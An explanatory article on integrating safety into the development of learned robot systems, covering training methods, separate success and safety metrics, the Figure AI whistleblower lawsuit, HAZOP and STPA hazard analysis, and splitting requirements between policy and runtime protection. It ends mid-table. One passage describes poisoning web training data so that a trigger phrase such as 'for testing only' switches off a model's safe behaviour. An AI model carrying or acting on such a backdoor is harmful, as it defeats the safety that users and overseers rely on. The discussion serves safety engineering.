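# Building safety into every development stage of learned robot systems

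## How a learned robot is developed and what can go wrong with it

A learned robot system is a robot whose actions come wholly or partly from a trained model. The term covers the robot's hardware and conventional software as well as the model. Older robots run on explicit programs. Engineers write a mathematical model of the machine and its job, then build a controller from it. That works well in structured, predictable places, but any change in the job means reprogramming (Psiris, Argyriou and colleagues, *Foundation Models in Robotics*, 2026). A learned robot gets its behaviour from data, so it copes better with places nobody modelled in advance, such as home kitchens. But nobody has written down what it will do there, so its developers have to find out by testing.

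One example of a learned robot is a mobile arm that clears a kitchen table. It has a wheeled base, an arm with a gripper and several cameras, and someone tells it to put the dishes in the sink. Its trained model, called the policy, maps what the robot senses and any instruction to its next action. A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a policy that maps camera images and a written or spoken instruction to robot actions. Most VLAs have three parts, according to *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (Li, Yin and colleagues, 2026): an encoder that turns images into numbers, a language model that combines those numbers with the instruction, and a decoder that produces motor commands.

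*π0.5* (Black, Brown and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar system, a VLA that uses two-armed robots on wheels to tidy kitchens and bedrooms in homes it never saw in training. The VLA sends target positions to the arms and a target speed to the base fifty times a second. Simple controllers track those targets without trajectory planning or collision detection, so if the VLA aims the gripper at a glass, nothing in that control software will stop it.

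Many policies also plan a short series of steps at a time. *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) describes a successor that predicts 50 steps and carries out 15 or 25 of them before it predicts again. At 50 steps a second, the robot moves for 0.3 or 0.5 seconds based on one look at the scene, which is long enough for a hand to reach across the table.

### From demonstrations to updates

Robot developers have largely borrowed their process from language models. *Unifying Embodied Foundation Models via a Model-to-Policy Formulation* (2026) divides this process into pretraining, post-training and deployment. For the table-clearing arm, it helps to divide it into smaller stages.

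Development starts with demonstrations, in which an operator steers the arm by remote control through the whole job while the system records images, joint positions and commands. An episode is one attempt, from the starting position to success, failure or a time limit. These recordings are slow to collect, so developers add a lot of other data. Black and colleagues had about 400 hours of recordings from mobile robots in about 100 homes, but 97.6% of the examples in their first training phase came from other robots, laboratory tasks, and images and text from the web.

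Pretraining on this mixture gives the model broad but shallow competence. In the simulated kitchens of *RoboCasa365* (2026), a model with pretraining alone scored over 40% on single-step tasks but did very poorly on tasks with several steps. Further training on the target tasks, called fine-tuning, improved it markedly. Fine-tuning comes in two main forms.

In imitation learning, also known as behaviour cloning, the model learns to reproduce what the demonstrator did. Training adjusts the model to maximise the average of log π(a | o, ℓ), the log-probability that the policy π gives to the demonstrated action a, given the observation o and the instruction ℓ. The formula has no term for completing the task or for avoiding harm, so the policy learns whatever is in the recordings, and the choice of recordings is decisive. For fine-tuning, Black and colleagues kept only robot episodes that had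 succeeded within a length limit. A demonstration in which the operator knocked over a glass but still cleared the table could pass such a filter. Errors also compound in imitation learning, because a small error takes the robot into a situation slightly unlike its training data, where it errs again. *Training in Deployment* (2026) gives this as a reason to keep training policies in the place where they will work.

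In reinforcement learning, the robot learns by trial and error instead of from a demonstrator. It attempts the task, a number called the reward scores what happened, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π*0.6*, applied this method to a VLA that folds laundry, assembles boxes and makes espresso. Their reward subtracts one point for every step, nothing more for a successful ending, and a large constant for a failed one.

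To train with that reward, developers have the robot work on the task while an expert watches some episodes and takes over when it goes wrong. They train a second model, the value function, on all the data so far to predict how many steps remain until success. Comparing its predictions before and after an action shows whether the action helped. The policy then trains on both good and bad actions, each labeled as an improvement or not. When the robot is put to work, developers give the policy the "improvement" label so that it produces actions of that kind. On some of the hardest tasks, this method more than doubled the number of successful completions per hour.

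Under the same reward, a two-minute kitchen clearing at 50 steps a second scores about −6,000. It scores the same if a knife falls over the edge, unless the person labelling the episode counts that as a failure. Labellers sometimes do. For the espresso task, Amin and colleagues did not count an attempt as a success if the robot dropped the filter holder or spilled the coffee. So a success label can capture some safety failures, but only those that someone thought to include.

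Throughout these stages, developers also use simulation to let the robot practice and to test it cheaply. In validation, the stage before release, they test the trained system against its requirements. Black and colleagues ran their robots in mock rooms and then in three real homes, and scored them by roughly the percentage of steps completed, so putting half the dishes in the sink earned about 50%. This score measures whether the robot can do the job in an unfamiliar kitchen, but not what else happens there while it works.

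At release, the system starts working for people outside the development team. The team that releases a robot may not have trained the underlying model. In October 2026 Physical Intelligence, which made the three π models above, opened a test version of a service that lets other developers upload data, fine-tune its models and run them on their own robots. A developer of the table-clearing arm might therefore control the last stages of development but know little about the first.

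Updates then start the cycle again. *Physical AI* (2026) describes the common arrangement, in which the robot gathers a batch of experience, the developer retrains the policy offline, and the new version goes through checks on the robot before the next batch. The model stays fixed between rounds, so developers can test a specific version. However, each round produces a different policy, so a test result applies only to the version tested.

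### Hazards, harms and two kinds of safety

A hazard is a condition that can lead to harm, and harm is the injury or damage itself. A bread knife with its handle over the table's edge is a hazard when a robot arm is sweeping past it, and the harm is the injury if the knife lands on someone's foot. Most encounters with a hazard end without harm, so a few dozen trials without injury are weak evidence that the robot is safe.

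*ForesightSafety-VLA* (Lyu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated episode in which a robot lifted a pot and completed its task. The final frame would show the pot in the right place, but not that the arm had spent about 40% of the episode inside the warning margin around a hot zone and about 60% too close to a spatial boundary. The arm never crossed the hot zone's limit, but it briefly crossed the spatial boundary.

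Developers turn a hazard into a safety requirement, which is a testable statement of what the robot must not do, or how rarely it may do it. "Be careful around knives" is too vague to test. *SafeVLA-Bench* (Fan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses measurable limits. An object the robot should not move may shift by at most 5 millimetres, an object in the gripper may tilt by at most 15 degrees in transit, and contact force must stay below 200 newtons. Deciding when these limits apply still takes judgement. For example, sliding a bottle into a wine rack requires tilting it, so the benchmark drops the tilt limit for that task.

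All of those examples concern physical safety, which covers collisions, excessive force, dropped objects and falls. *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots* (Sinha, Dixit and colleagues, 2026) formally defines it as keeping the robot and its surroundings out of a set of unsafe physical states, described by quantities such as position, speed and force. Engineers have decades of methods for doing this because sensors can estimate these quantities and mathematics can bound them.

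Semantic safety concerns harm that depends on what things mean. The table-clearing arm might hand a bowl of peanuts to a guest with a nut allergy, moving gently and keeping every force within limits. The same motion toward a guest without the allergy would be harmless. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025) introduced a large test set for such cases. It describes the constraints involved as common sense and too numerous to list, and gives the examples of a soft toy on a hot stove and a knife pointing at a person.

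The knife example shows that the boundary is blurry, because the angle is a matter of geometry but the reason it matters is not. Sinha and colleagues therefore treat the two as ends of a spectrum. Toward the semantic end, the judgement depends more on context, and more time tends to pass between the mistake and the injury. They leave open whether one set of methods can cover the whole range. Developers currently tend to combine several. For example, *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025), on Google DeepMind's robot models, describes reasoning about the meaning of an action at the higher level and separate physical mechanisms, such as collision avoidance, at the lower level.

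### Why success and safety need separate measurements

A robot arm told to fetch a cup from behind a knife may succeed or fail, and in either case it may or may not knock the knife down. A success rate, the share of attempts in which the robot completes its task, doesn't show whether the knife fell. A measure of safety alone doesn't show whether the robot fetched the cup, so an arm that never moves would score perfectly.

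Lyu and colleagues counted all four outcomes for four policies in simulated tabletop scenes with built-in hazards:

| Policy | Success, no violation | Success with violation | Failure, no violation | Failure with violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-oft | 42% | 6% | 37% | 15% |
| RDT | 30% | 10% | 34% | 26% |
| DP | 24% | 10% | 34% | 32% |
| ACT | 20% | 12% | 31% | 37% |

ACT's success rate is 32% if attempts that complete the task despite a violation are counted as successes, and 20% if they are not. A reader who sees either figure without its definition cannot tell whether it includes those attempts.

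Policies that become good at their tasks still break safety rules. Fan and colleagues scored 24 policies on two existing simulated benchmarks whose success rates don't account for safety violations. On the tabletop benchmark, fifteen policies succeeded in more than 90% of attempts by that standard, but each broke at least one safety rule in 18–28% of all attempts. On the kitchen benchmark, 38–56% of each policy's successful runs included a violation. The policy with the highest success rate there, 81.9%, ranked sixth of nine on safety.

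A mobile arm also has to drive to the table, and a navigation test can count a trip as successful even if the robot hits something on the way. *Successful but Unsafe* (2026) examined six published navigation agents in a simulator that lets an agent slide along an obstacle after hitting it. Between 38.5% and 56.8% of successful trips included contact. When the simulator stopped the agent at the obstacle instead, success rates fell by 11.7 to 36.1 percentage points, which shows that some of the original successes had depended on sliding along obstacles.

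The two manipulation studies disagree on whether more capable policies tend to be safer. Lyu and colleagues found that the strongest policy did best on every important measure, and they concluded that safety is largely a by-product of good perception and control. Fan and colleagues, who tested many more policies, found only a weak link between success and safety within any one set of tasks. In one group of five kitchen policies, success rose from 43.1% to 81.9% while the share of safe runs stayed at about half. Some link is plausible, since failed runs in their data broke a rule far more often than successful ones (58% against 22%), but it is too weak to infer a policy's safety from its success rate.

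These percentages measure rule violations, not injuries. Under Fan and colleagues' rules, nudging a salt shaker 6 millimetres counts as a violation, and their scenes contain no people. Their simulator also computes brief impacts imprecisely. In one kitchen task, every successful run of every policy broke a rule, which may mean that the task or the rule needs changing. Moderate changes to the thresholds left the ranking of policies largely intact, so the comparisons between policies are more reliable than the absolute percentages. There is little evidence from hardware. In a small pilot on a real arm, 4 of 26 successful runs were unsafe.

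### What it means to integrate safety

Safety is integrated into development when the same requirement shapes the data, the training objective, the test criteria and the runtime limits. Suppose the requirement is that the kitchen arm may displace a knife it was not asked to move in at most one clearing in a thousand. The people collecting demonstrations then put knives on the table, some near the edge, and mark the episodes in which the arm touched one. Training counts each touch as a safety cost, recorded separately from the task reward. Testers count touches in both successful and failed attempts, over enough attempts to measure a rate as low as one in a thousand. On the finished robot, runtime protection (any mechanism that checks, changes or stops the policy's actions) slows the arm near a knife, using the same definition of "near" as the tests.

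Sinha and colleagues argue for safety decisions at each of these stages, and using the same definition of safety throughout helps avoid practical problems. If only the runtime check covers knives, it will keep interrupting a policy whose training rewarded the shortest path past them. If the tests measure something different from the training objective, an improvement in one may not appear in the other.

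Fan and colleagues give a small example of using test results in training. They scored 1,600 simulated attempts by one policy with their test rules and built 607 pairs of attempts from the same starting position. Both attempts in each pair had succeeded, but only one had been safe. Training the policy to prefer the safe attempt raised its share of safe runs from 85.0% to 90.8%, averaged over three training runs, while its success rate, which ignores violations, fell from 99.5% to 98.7%. The success score could not have been used to pick the safe attempt, because it rated both attempts in each pair the same.

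A limit in newtons or millimetres is easy to apply at every stage because the same number can be used throughout. The peanut rule has no such number, so the developer has to collect examples of it, testers have to create situations where it applies, and a runtime check would have to recognise both the food and the guest.

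## Why safety is often added after performance tuning

Carrying one requirement through every stage means doing safety work early, when developers have several reasons to put it off. Much of the delay comes from the way they measure progress, collect data and divide up the work. Sinha and colleagues call it a common misconception that safety can wait until someone has built a sufficiently capable robot, but these practices would delay safety work even if nobody believed that.

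### What pushes safety work back

Developers usually publish a success rate, which influences what they work on. In September 2026 Figure AI, a Californian maker of humanoid robots, said its robots had completed 237 of 420 household trials, about 56%, in 30 homes where they had not trained. *Leader spotlight* (2026), Modern Robotics & A.I.'s profile of Figure's founder Brett Adcock, reports the result. A completion count like this doesn't show how many trials included a collision or a dropped knife.

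A team whose managers judge it by how many tasks its robot completes has little reason to spend a month reducing knife contacts, and may have a reason to avoid it. Fan and colleagues' safety training slightly lowered their policy's success rate, so a team that always kept the version with the highest success rate would have discarded the safer one.

Sinha and colleagues write that the training data developers gather and release is mostly expert recordings of successful outcomes, and that a badly designed collection process can reward people for volume over quality. A developer who later wants to train against near misses may find hardly any in the recordings and have to start collecting again.

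That second collection takes a lot of robot time. If the kitchen arm knocks a knife off the table once in a thousand clearings, and each clearing takes two minutes, the developer would need on average about 33 hours to see one fall and over 3,300 hours to see a hundred. That is more than eight times the hours of mobile-robot recordings that Black and colleagues had for π0.5. Staging the accident, with a knife at the table's edge and someone standing nearby, would save time but might injure the person. Sinha and colleagues acknowledge this trade-off and say that researchers have largely left it unexplored. A world model, a trained model that predicts what will happen next in a scene, can replace some of these trials, but it predicts poorly when events are unlike its training data, as a rare accident is likely to be.

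Most current robotics work also goes into pretraining, the first stage of training, according to Sinha and colleagues. They say the later tuning that gave language models much of their safety is far less developed in robotics, though they give no figures. Figure's spending is loosely consistent with this. The company agreed to an initial $3.5 billion computing deal in September 2026, and Adcock said that data and compute were largely what Figure still needed to put a robot in every home. But later training and testing also use computing power, so it's unclear from the deal how Figure divides its effort.

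Specific hazards are hard to address during pretraining. For example, a limit on how far a robot arm may push a knife has no obvious application to a captioned photograph from the web. Even a careful developer may therefore leave that limit until fine-tuning, when less time remains before launch.

Specialisation among researchers encourages the same delay. *Embodied Robot Manipulation in the Era of Foundation Models* (Song, Bai and colleagues, 2025) divides robot manipulation into planning, action modelling and motor control, and concentrates on the first two. Limits on force and speed are often part of motor control, so a researcher can do respectable work on policies without working on them. Song and colleagues list safer deployment last among four future directions, but the order of a list is weak evidence of priorities, and they do warn that robot programs written by language models may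 contain unsafe sequences of actions.

This split is older than learned robots. A factory arm traditionally works inside a cage. It has an emergency stop and a safety-rated controller, which is a computer designed to detect dangerous faults, including its own, and bring the arm to a safe state. These protections don't depend on the details of the task program, so one engineer can write the program and leave the cage to whoever installs the arm. People outside stay safe as long as the cage holds. Developers who bring this habit to a learned robot will tend to treat safety as another team's job, to be done near the end.

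In Electronic Design's *The Case for a Safety-First Foundation in Embodied AI* (2025), Andrew Singletary, who runs the safety-software company 3Laws, describes a drawback of this arrangement during development. When a traditional safety system detects a problem, it stops the robot and ends the test. Because the system runs separately from the software that chose the action, developers learn little about what went wrong.

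Singletary also blames funding and staffing. He says young companies concentrate on demonstrations for investors and postpone safety until it costs far more to add, and that the problem is worse when the people building the robot lack safety expertise. He gives no measurements of the extra cost, and he has a commercial interest because he sells the kind of software he recommends. A lawsuit against Figure describes similar pressures in more detail, but the company disputes that account.

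### The Figure AI lawsuit

Robert Gruendel joined Figure in the autumn of 2024 and became its head of product safety. The company fired him on September 2, 2025, and he sued on November 21 in the federal court for the Northern District of California. Bloomberg Law's *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks* (2025) reports that he accuses Figure of dismissing several of his concerns and proposals because it wanted to bring a humanoid to market quickly.

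Gizmodo's *You Must Read This Riveting Whistleblower Lawsuit About Allegedly Dangerous Robots* describes Gruendel's complaint, which alleges that the company had no formal safety procedures, incident reporting or risk assessment for its robots when he arrived. He also alleges that Adcock and the chief engineer, Kyle Edelberg, approved a safety roadmap but told him they disliked written product requirements. If so, requirements would have been hard to carry through development, because the people collecting data and the people running tests would have had no shared document to work from.

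Gruendel says Adcock asked him in early 2025 what it would take to put the robots in homes. He says he wrote a second roadmap, published it inside the company and held a meeting about it, which Adcock skipped, and then sent Adcock a shorter version but got no response. His worries about home use included unreliable sensing of people near the robot and unfinished safety certification for fully autonomous operation, according to *‘Skull-Cracking Force’* (2025), an article on the complaint.

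Gruendel says he presented a product safety plan to two prospective investors and that it helped secure their money. His most serious allegation about safety planning is that the company then "gutted" the plan in the same month the funding round closed (Ngo, 2025, *Engineer says he was fired after warning Figure AI*). According to *‘Skull-Cracking Force’*, Edelberg downgraded the commitments. Gruendel says he warned the company's leaders that people could interpret the change as fraudulent.

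He says that in impact tests in July 2025, the Figure 02 robot hit with twenty times the force at which a person feels pain. He calculated that this was more than twice the force needed to fracture an adult's skull. He also says a malfunctioning robot punched a steel refrigerator door, narrowly missing an employee and leaving a gash about 6 millimetres deep. He alleges that Figure dropped the certification of its emergency stop, and that it removed another safety feature because an engineer disliked how it looked.

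Figure denies the allegations. A spokesperson told CNBC that the company had dismissed Gruendel for poor performance and would thoroughly discredit his "falsehoods" in court. Gruendel says the company told him at the time that the reason was a change in business direction, and that it had given him a raise and a favourable review only weeks earlier. No claim in the case had gone to trial as of December 6, 2026, according to Modern Robotics & A.I.

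A verdict might not settle whether the robots were dangerous. DDG's *Safety of Humanoid Robots and Whistleblower Protections* (2025), a law firm's note on the case, identifies three claims under California law, all about the dismissal. One of the statutes protects employees who disclose what they reasonably believe to be a violation of law, so Gruendel could win on that claim even if his belief was wrong. He could also lose because Figure had dismissed him for another reason, even if the robots were as dangerous as he says.

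The case is still an allegation about how commercial pressure can affect safety work. Gruendel says he found no formal safety process at Figure when the company was about two years old and already had its second robot, and that it then cut back the safety plan it had acquired. If he is right, starting late was only part of the problem. An earlier plan wouldn't have prevented the cuts if leaders could still shrink it without delaying the launch.

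### The argument for building safety in from the start

In their September 2026 paper, Sinha and colleagues use five main premises to argue that safety is an end-to-end design problem, meaning that developers should make decisions about it at every stage, from collecting data to choosing hardware.

One argument for building safety in from the start is that a general-purpose robot faces more hazards than anyone can list, because many depend on context. Turning off a building's electricity may be safe only during scheduled maintenance. A robot told to clean a kitchen has to avoid mixing bleach and ammonia, even though nobody mentioned the danger. A team that adds safety at the end can write checks only for the hazards it has thought of, so it will miss some. The premise that the hazards can't all be listed is convincing for a robot that takes any instruction in any home, but much weaker for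 a robot with one job.

Another premise is that early choices limit what later work can fix. Hardware is the clearest case, since a robot that cannot smell may serve spoiled milk, and fine-tuning won't give it a sense of smell. The model's design can impose similar limits. If the model has no memory, the robot may pick up a jar by a lid it loosened a minute ago. Training data can also cause lasting trouble. Someone could plant text in the web data used to train a language model so that a phrase such as "for testing only" switches off safe behaviour, and a robot developer who builds on that model often can't inspect the data.

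The claim is weaker for ordinary unsafe behavior. Fan and colleagues made a finished policy safer with a little further training. Their method required a policy that already behaved safely some of the time and a simulator that could distinguish safe attempts from unsafe ones. It would not have worked for a hazard that the policy always handled wrongly or that the simulator couldn't represent.

Sinha and colleagues also doubt that later training is enough to make a robot system safe. Trials on real robots are expensive and dangerous, and they rarely include the unusual events that may matter most. Tuning a model for safety might also erode the general skills that made it useful, though they present this as an open question. Their comparison with language models partly weakens their argument, because by their own account much of the safety of those models emerged in post-training, after the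 models had acquired broad abilities. That precedent supports working on safety during training, but gives less reason to start before pretraining.

Their fourth premise concerns runtime protections, which they call guardrails. To protect a robot that does many jobs in many places, a guardrail may need an equally broad understanding of what is dangerous. A force limit, for example, won't stop the arm from handing peanuts to a guest who is allergic to them. The robot could ask a person whenever it is unsure, but frequent requests would overwhelm the operators and slow the work. Sinha and colleagues call broad automatic guardrails an open challenge, but they have not shown that a good one is impossible. A developer who postpones safety takes the risk that none will be available in time.

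The last premise is that final testing cannot make up for earlier neglect. Real-world safety testing is slow and costly, and it exposes people and property to the dangers under study, so developers have to rely heavily on simulation and other offline tests. Those tests can differ from reality in ways that are hard to measure. And if a late test shows that the cameras can't see a child behind the counter, the developer has to rework the hardware anyway.

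Together, these premises make a strong case for early decisions about sensors, memory and what to record. They offer less guidance on when training should start to penalise unsafe behaviour. The paper also relies on argument and includes no experiment comparing the cost and results of two versions of the same robot, one with early safety work and one with late.

### The case for adding safety later

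People won't have a robot in their kitchens until it can do something useful, so at first there may be few people to protect. Early plans also change, and a team that spends months on safety rules for knives will have wasted much of that time if its robot ends up folding laundry. According to Modern Robotics & A.I., Adcock says that Figure will sell robots to consumers only after it has proven safety and reliability. That order makes sense if safety and reliability can be proven at the end, which Sinha and colleagues doubt.

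Greater competence may also remove some hazards without any special effort, although Lyu and colleagues and Fan and colleagues disagree on how closely safety follows success. In Fan and colleagues' tests, failed runs broke more rules, so a developer could decide to improve the robot's skills first. But the same pattern means a robot may be most dangerous to the people developing it while it is still unskilled. An arm's strength comes from its motors, so a powerful arm can break someone's wrist even with a bad policy.

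Another argument for a safety layer independent of the policy is that engineers can test it more thoroughly. An engineer can examine the circuit that cuts power when a gate opens and test each way it might fail, which nobody can do for a policy with billions of learned parameters. The circuit also stays the same when the developer retrains the policy, so its test results remain valid. Sinha and colleagues accept that established methods give strong assurances about physical safety and have worked on vehicles, drones and space robots. Singletary cites a test aircraft on which his company's software kept pilots within preset limits on altitude, location and acceleration.

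Independence is a good reason to keep some protection outside the policy, but it isn't a reason to add that protection late. Singletary himself wants a separate layer from the first day. It would correct a dangerous movement, let the test continue and report the movement the policy had commanded, so that developers could use the reports while still training the policy.

The most technical objection to early safety work is that penalties can stop a robot from learning. Most attempts fail at the start of reinforcement learning. Suppose developers subtract w points each time the kitchen arm touches something it shouldn't. Let p be the chance that an attempt succeeds, G the number of points by which a success beats a failure, and v the average number of bad touches in an attempt. If standing still scores the same as any other failure, trying is worthwhile only when

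p × G > w × v.

For example, suppose G is 8,000 points, w is 1,000 points and v is one touch per attempt. Trying then raises the arm's expected score only if it succeeds more than 12.5% of the time. An arm that succeeds 5% of the time gains 400 points on average from trying and loses 1,000, so training pushes it towards doing nothing. An arm that succeeds 60% of the time gains 4,800 points and loses the same 1,000, so training favours trying, and the arm can improve its score further by touching fewer things.

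These numbers are invented, but they show why a developer might wait before applying a full penalty. They don't justify waiting to count the touches, because the developer can record every touch from the first attempt and leave the penalty at zero until the arm has some skill. Recording requires a person or a sensor to detect each touch, but it doesn't train the arm to avoid attempting the task.

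### A caged arm and a home robot

How well each argument holds up depends largely on who can get near the robot. Compare an arm that packs boxes in a locked cage, where opening the gate stops it, with a mobile arm that clears tables in family homes:

| Premise | Caged arm | Home robot |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody can list all the hazards | Mostly false. The job and the objects rarely change. | True. Guests, food and furniture change all the time. |
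| Early choices limit later fixes | True for damage to goods, but the cage protects people whatever the arm's sensors miss. | True. The robot can't avoid a child it can't detect. |
| Practice on the real robot is dangerous | Mainly for the equipment. | For people too, once practice moves into homes. |
| A guardrail must understand the scene | False. A switch on the gate is enough to protect people outside. | True for allergies and chemicals, but not for limits on force. |
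| An unskilled robot is harmless | Nearly true for people outside the cage. | False if the arm is strong enough to injure someone. |
| An independent layer is easier to check | True, and it covers most of the danger to people. | True, but it covers only what it can measure. |
| Early penalties slow learning | Can be true. The developer can wait. | Can be true. The developer can wait in simulation, but not with a family in the room. |

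Adding safety after the policy is reasonable for the caged arm. The fence must be in place before the arm first moves at full power, but the people training the policy can ignore it. They still have to consider broken goods and the technicians who enter the cage for repairs.

The argument for early safety work is much stronger for the home robot. The developer should still want an independent layer that limits its force and speed. But people share the robot's workspace, and cutting the power isn't always safe. A two-legged robot may fall over, and an arm holding a pan of hot oil may drop it.

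A developer can also start with the first kind of robot and end up with the second. Figure shifted its focus from industrial work to homes in 2025, and Gruendel says his concerns grew then. A team that makes this move loses the cage and every safety argument that depended on it. If the team never recorded how its policy behaves around people, because no people were ever inside the cage, it will have to start that work after the robot's sensors, data and model are already fixed.

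## Turning hazards into requirements that every stage can use

Developers who start safety work early have to write requirements before they have a finished robot to test. They describe where the robot will work, look for hazards there, rate how serious each one is, and write down what must not happen. Then they decide which part of the robot has to prevent it and what to measure.

### Describing the operating domain

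The operating domain covers the places, tasks, objects and people for which developers design and test the robot. For the table-clearing arm, it might include kitchens with level floors, tableware of up to 2 kilograms, and families with children and pets. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) calls for a written description of the domain before anyone sets requirements for a trained model, because the setting affects how much the model has to get right. In one of its examples, the requirements for software that screens X-rays for cancer depend partly on how closely an independent clinician checks the results. Similarly, the kitchen arm needs stricter limits if no adult will be there to stop it.

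The description also has to cover what can change during a task. *Building Trustworthy Household Robots through Open-World Safety* (Tsai, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot carrying a hot drink past a person or a dog. Someone may move a chair into its path, the floor may be more slippery than expected, or a new instruction may arrive while it still holds the cup. The paper pairs each change with a safe outcome. For example, if a new instruction arrives, the robot has to put the drink somewhere secure first.

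### Finding hazards with HAZOP and STPA

A team that lists whatever dangers come to mind tends to list collisions and little else. Structured methods make the team consider each function of the robot in turn.

One such method is HAZOP (hazard and operability study), which dates from the 1970s and is common in the chemical industry. The analyst combines each part of the process with guide words such as "no", "more", "less", "late" and "reverse". "Flow" with "reverse", for example, suggests a product running backwards through a pipe. The analyst then works out the possible causes and consequences.

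*Hazard analysis of human-robot interactions with HAZOP-UML* (Guiochet, 2016) adapted the method to robots that work near people. One was a walking aid that helps frail patients stand up. It should start only if its battery has enough charge. Applying "no" to that condition describes a robot that starts with a weak battery and stops halfway, so the patient may fall. The analyst therefore recommended calculating the worst-case power use in advance. Applying "other than" describes a robot that wrongly reads a good battery as flat and refuses to start. That confuses the patient but hurts nobody, so the analyst made no recommendation.

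For the kitchen arm, an analyst might apply guide words to the function "slow down when a person comes near":

| Guide word | What goes wrong | What could follow |
|---|---|---|
| No | The arm doesn't slow down. | It hits a hand at full speed. |
| Less | It slows down too little. | It bruises the hand. |
| Late | It starts braking after the person has reached in. | It hits the hand while still braking. |
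| As well as | It slows down and also opens the gripper. | A knife falls on someone's foot. |
| Other than | It slows down for a coat on a chair, but not for the child beside it. | It hits the child. |

The dropped knife is the kind of hazard that a team thinking only about collisions could miss.

Guiochet's three robot studies each took less than half a month of one person's time and found between 16 and 28 hazards. In the largest, the analyst considered 2,520 deviations, most of which did not lead to a hazard. This analysis takes little effort compared with collecting a second set of training data. But the guide words only help the analyst imagine what could go wrong, and Guiochet accepts that no single method finds every hazard.

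STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis), developed by the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, starts from the idea that accidents come from inadequate control and can happen even when no part has broken. The analyst names the losses to prevent and the hazards that lead to them, then draws a diagram of who or what controls the system. The analyst then looks for unsafe control actions, which are commands that would lead to a hazard in a particular context. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) lists four cases to consider for every command: not giving it, giving it, giving it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, and applying it for the wrong duration. Finally, the analyst works out why each unsafe action might occur and writes requirements to prevent it.

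For example, the kitchen arm may hit someone if the "stop" command never comes or comes too late. If the stop ends too soon, the arm may start moving while a hand is still in the way. But stopping can also cause harm, such as when the arm freezes with its gripper closed on a finger. The developer then needs a requirement to release trapped people as well as one to stop.

Learned policies make this analysis harder because they often have no separate command for an analyst to examine. Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues (2026), in *RL-STPA*, dealt with this by dividing a simulated drone's delivery flight into phases and testing its policy in each. The drone had to stay at least 0.25 metres from obstacles. In still air it got past a single tree in all 20 trials but still broke the 0.25-metre rule. In a 9-metre-per-second wind it succeeded in only 55% of trials. They blamed this mainly on steering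 too weakly or too strongly, which they had already listed as an unsafe control action. Tests like these can show when a policy goes wrong but don't fully explain why.

### Rating hazards and writing the requirement

Severity is how bad an injury could be, and exposure is how often someone is in a position to suffer it. A person may sit within the arm's reach during most table clearings, but a pan of hot oil may be on the table only once a month. Developers also want to know how likely each failure is, but Guiochet found that this was usually too complex or impossible to work out during the analysis. Early ratings therefore depend mostly on severity and exposure.

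Injury records can help estimate how severe the harm from a hazard could be. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) drew on a US system that collects about 500,000 emergency-department cases a year from roughly 100 hospitals. Each case includes a short account of what happened. These records show how people get hurt around knives and stoves, but not how often a robot would hurt them.

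The rating helps a developer decide how rare the event has to be. Hawkins and colleagues suggest basing that decision on the performance of an existing system, published standards, or the views of experts and users. The decision is partly a value judgement, so the developer should record who made it and why.

A requirement should also state when it applies. *SafeStage* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests for hazards during the task and for those that remain after the robot has finished. A kitchen arm that touches nobody but leaves a knife sticking out over the table's edge would fail only the check at the end.

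The developer also has to decide what the robot should do when it can't go on safely. Refusing is only one option. The six responses in *EmbodiSafety* (2026), a test of how robots' planning models respond to hazards, include asking a question, continuing under an explicit safety limit, recovering from a mistake and calling for a person.

### Dividing a requirement between the policy, runtime protection and hardware

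Suppose the kitchen arm might hit someone hard. The developer requires that it make at most 1 over-force contact (more than 100 newtons) with a person per 10,000 tasks, including failed ones. These figures are invented.

The next step is to decide how much of the safety requirement each part of the robot must meet. Padding or weaker motors can make every contact gentler, runtime protection can slow the arm near people, and the policy can learn to keep the arm away from them. Hawkins and colleagues note that the trained model may face less strict requirements if a conventional component backs it up. They also want developers to include human supervisors in this allocation, but to allow for their tendency to trust automation too much.

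In this example the hardware is fixed, and the developer divides the requirement between the policy and runtime protection. The policy alone may make 1 dangerous approach per 100 tasks. A dangerous approach means commanding the gripper to move faster than 0.25 metres per second within 30 centimetres of a person. Runtime protection may miss 1 in 100 of those approaches. To be cautious, the developer assumes that every miss ends in an over-force contact:

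1/100 × 1/100 = 1/10,000.

The division makes testing easier, because a rate of 1 in 100 is much easier to check than 1 in 10,000. But it leaves none of the allowance for other causes, such as a failed brake or a person walking into the arm, so a careful developer would set both limits lower.

The multiplication is correct only if 1 in 100 is the chance that runtime protection misses an approach this policy actually makes. Developers often measure the miss rate separately, by staging approaches in a test room. Using the staged rate assumes the two failures are independent, so that whatever makes the policy go wrong does not make runtime protection more likely to fail.

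A shared camera breaks this assumption. Over 10,000 tasks, the policy may make 100 dangerous approaches. If 20 of them happen because steam on the camera hides the person, runtime protection will miss all 20, because it relies on the same camera. It will also miss 1 in 100 of the other 80, or 0.8 on average. The total is 20.8 over-force contacts, about 21 times the limit. Yet the policy has met its requirement of at most 1 dangerous approach per 100 tasks, and runtime protection may have passed its own test with a clean lens. Even one fogged approach among the 100 would almost double the expected number of contacts, to 1.99.

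Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* compares the company's semantic, physical and operational safeguards to slices of Swiss cheese, none of them a perfect barrier. If two safeguards rely on the same camera, a single camera fault can defeat both.

The developer could give runtime protection a different kind of sensor, such as one that measures force in the joints, although that detects a person only on contact. The developer could also have the arm stop when the camera fails. *How Long Until Your Robot Ignores You?* (2026) describes a single hardware check in which a humanoid held still after someone disconnected its camera. Fog is harder to detect than a disconnected camera because the images keep arriving. With either option, the tests should measure how often runtime protection misses the policy's own dangerous approaches, including those the policy makes when the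 lens is fogged.

### One requirement in three forms

Each stage of development needs the requirement in a form it can use:

| Stage | Form | For the kitchen arm |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Safety cost | Each task with a dangerous approach adds 1 to the cost. The average must stay below 0.01 per task. |
| Validation | Pass criterion | The tests must give good evidence that the policy makes a dangerous approach in at most 1 task in 100, and that runtime protection misses at most 1 in 100 of those approaches. |
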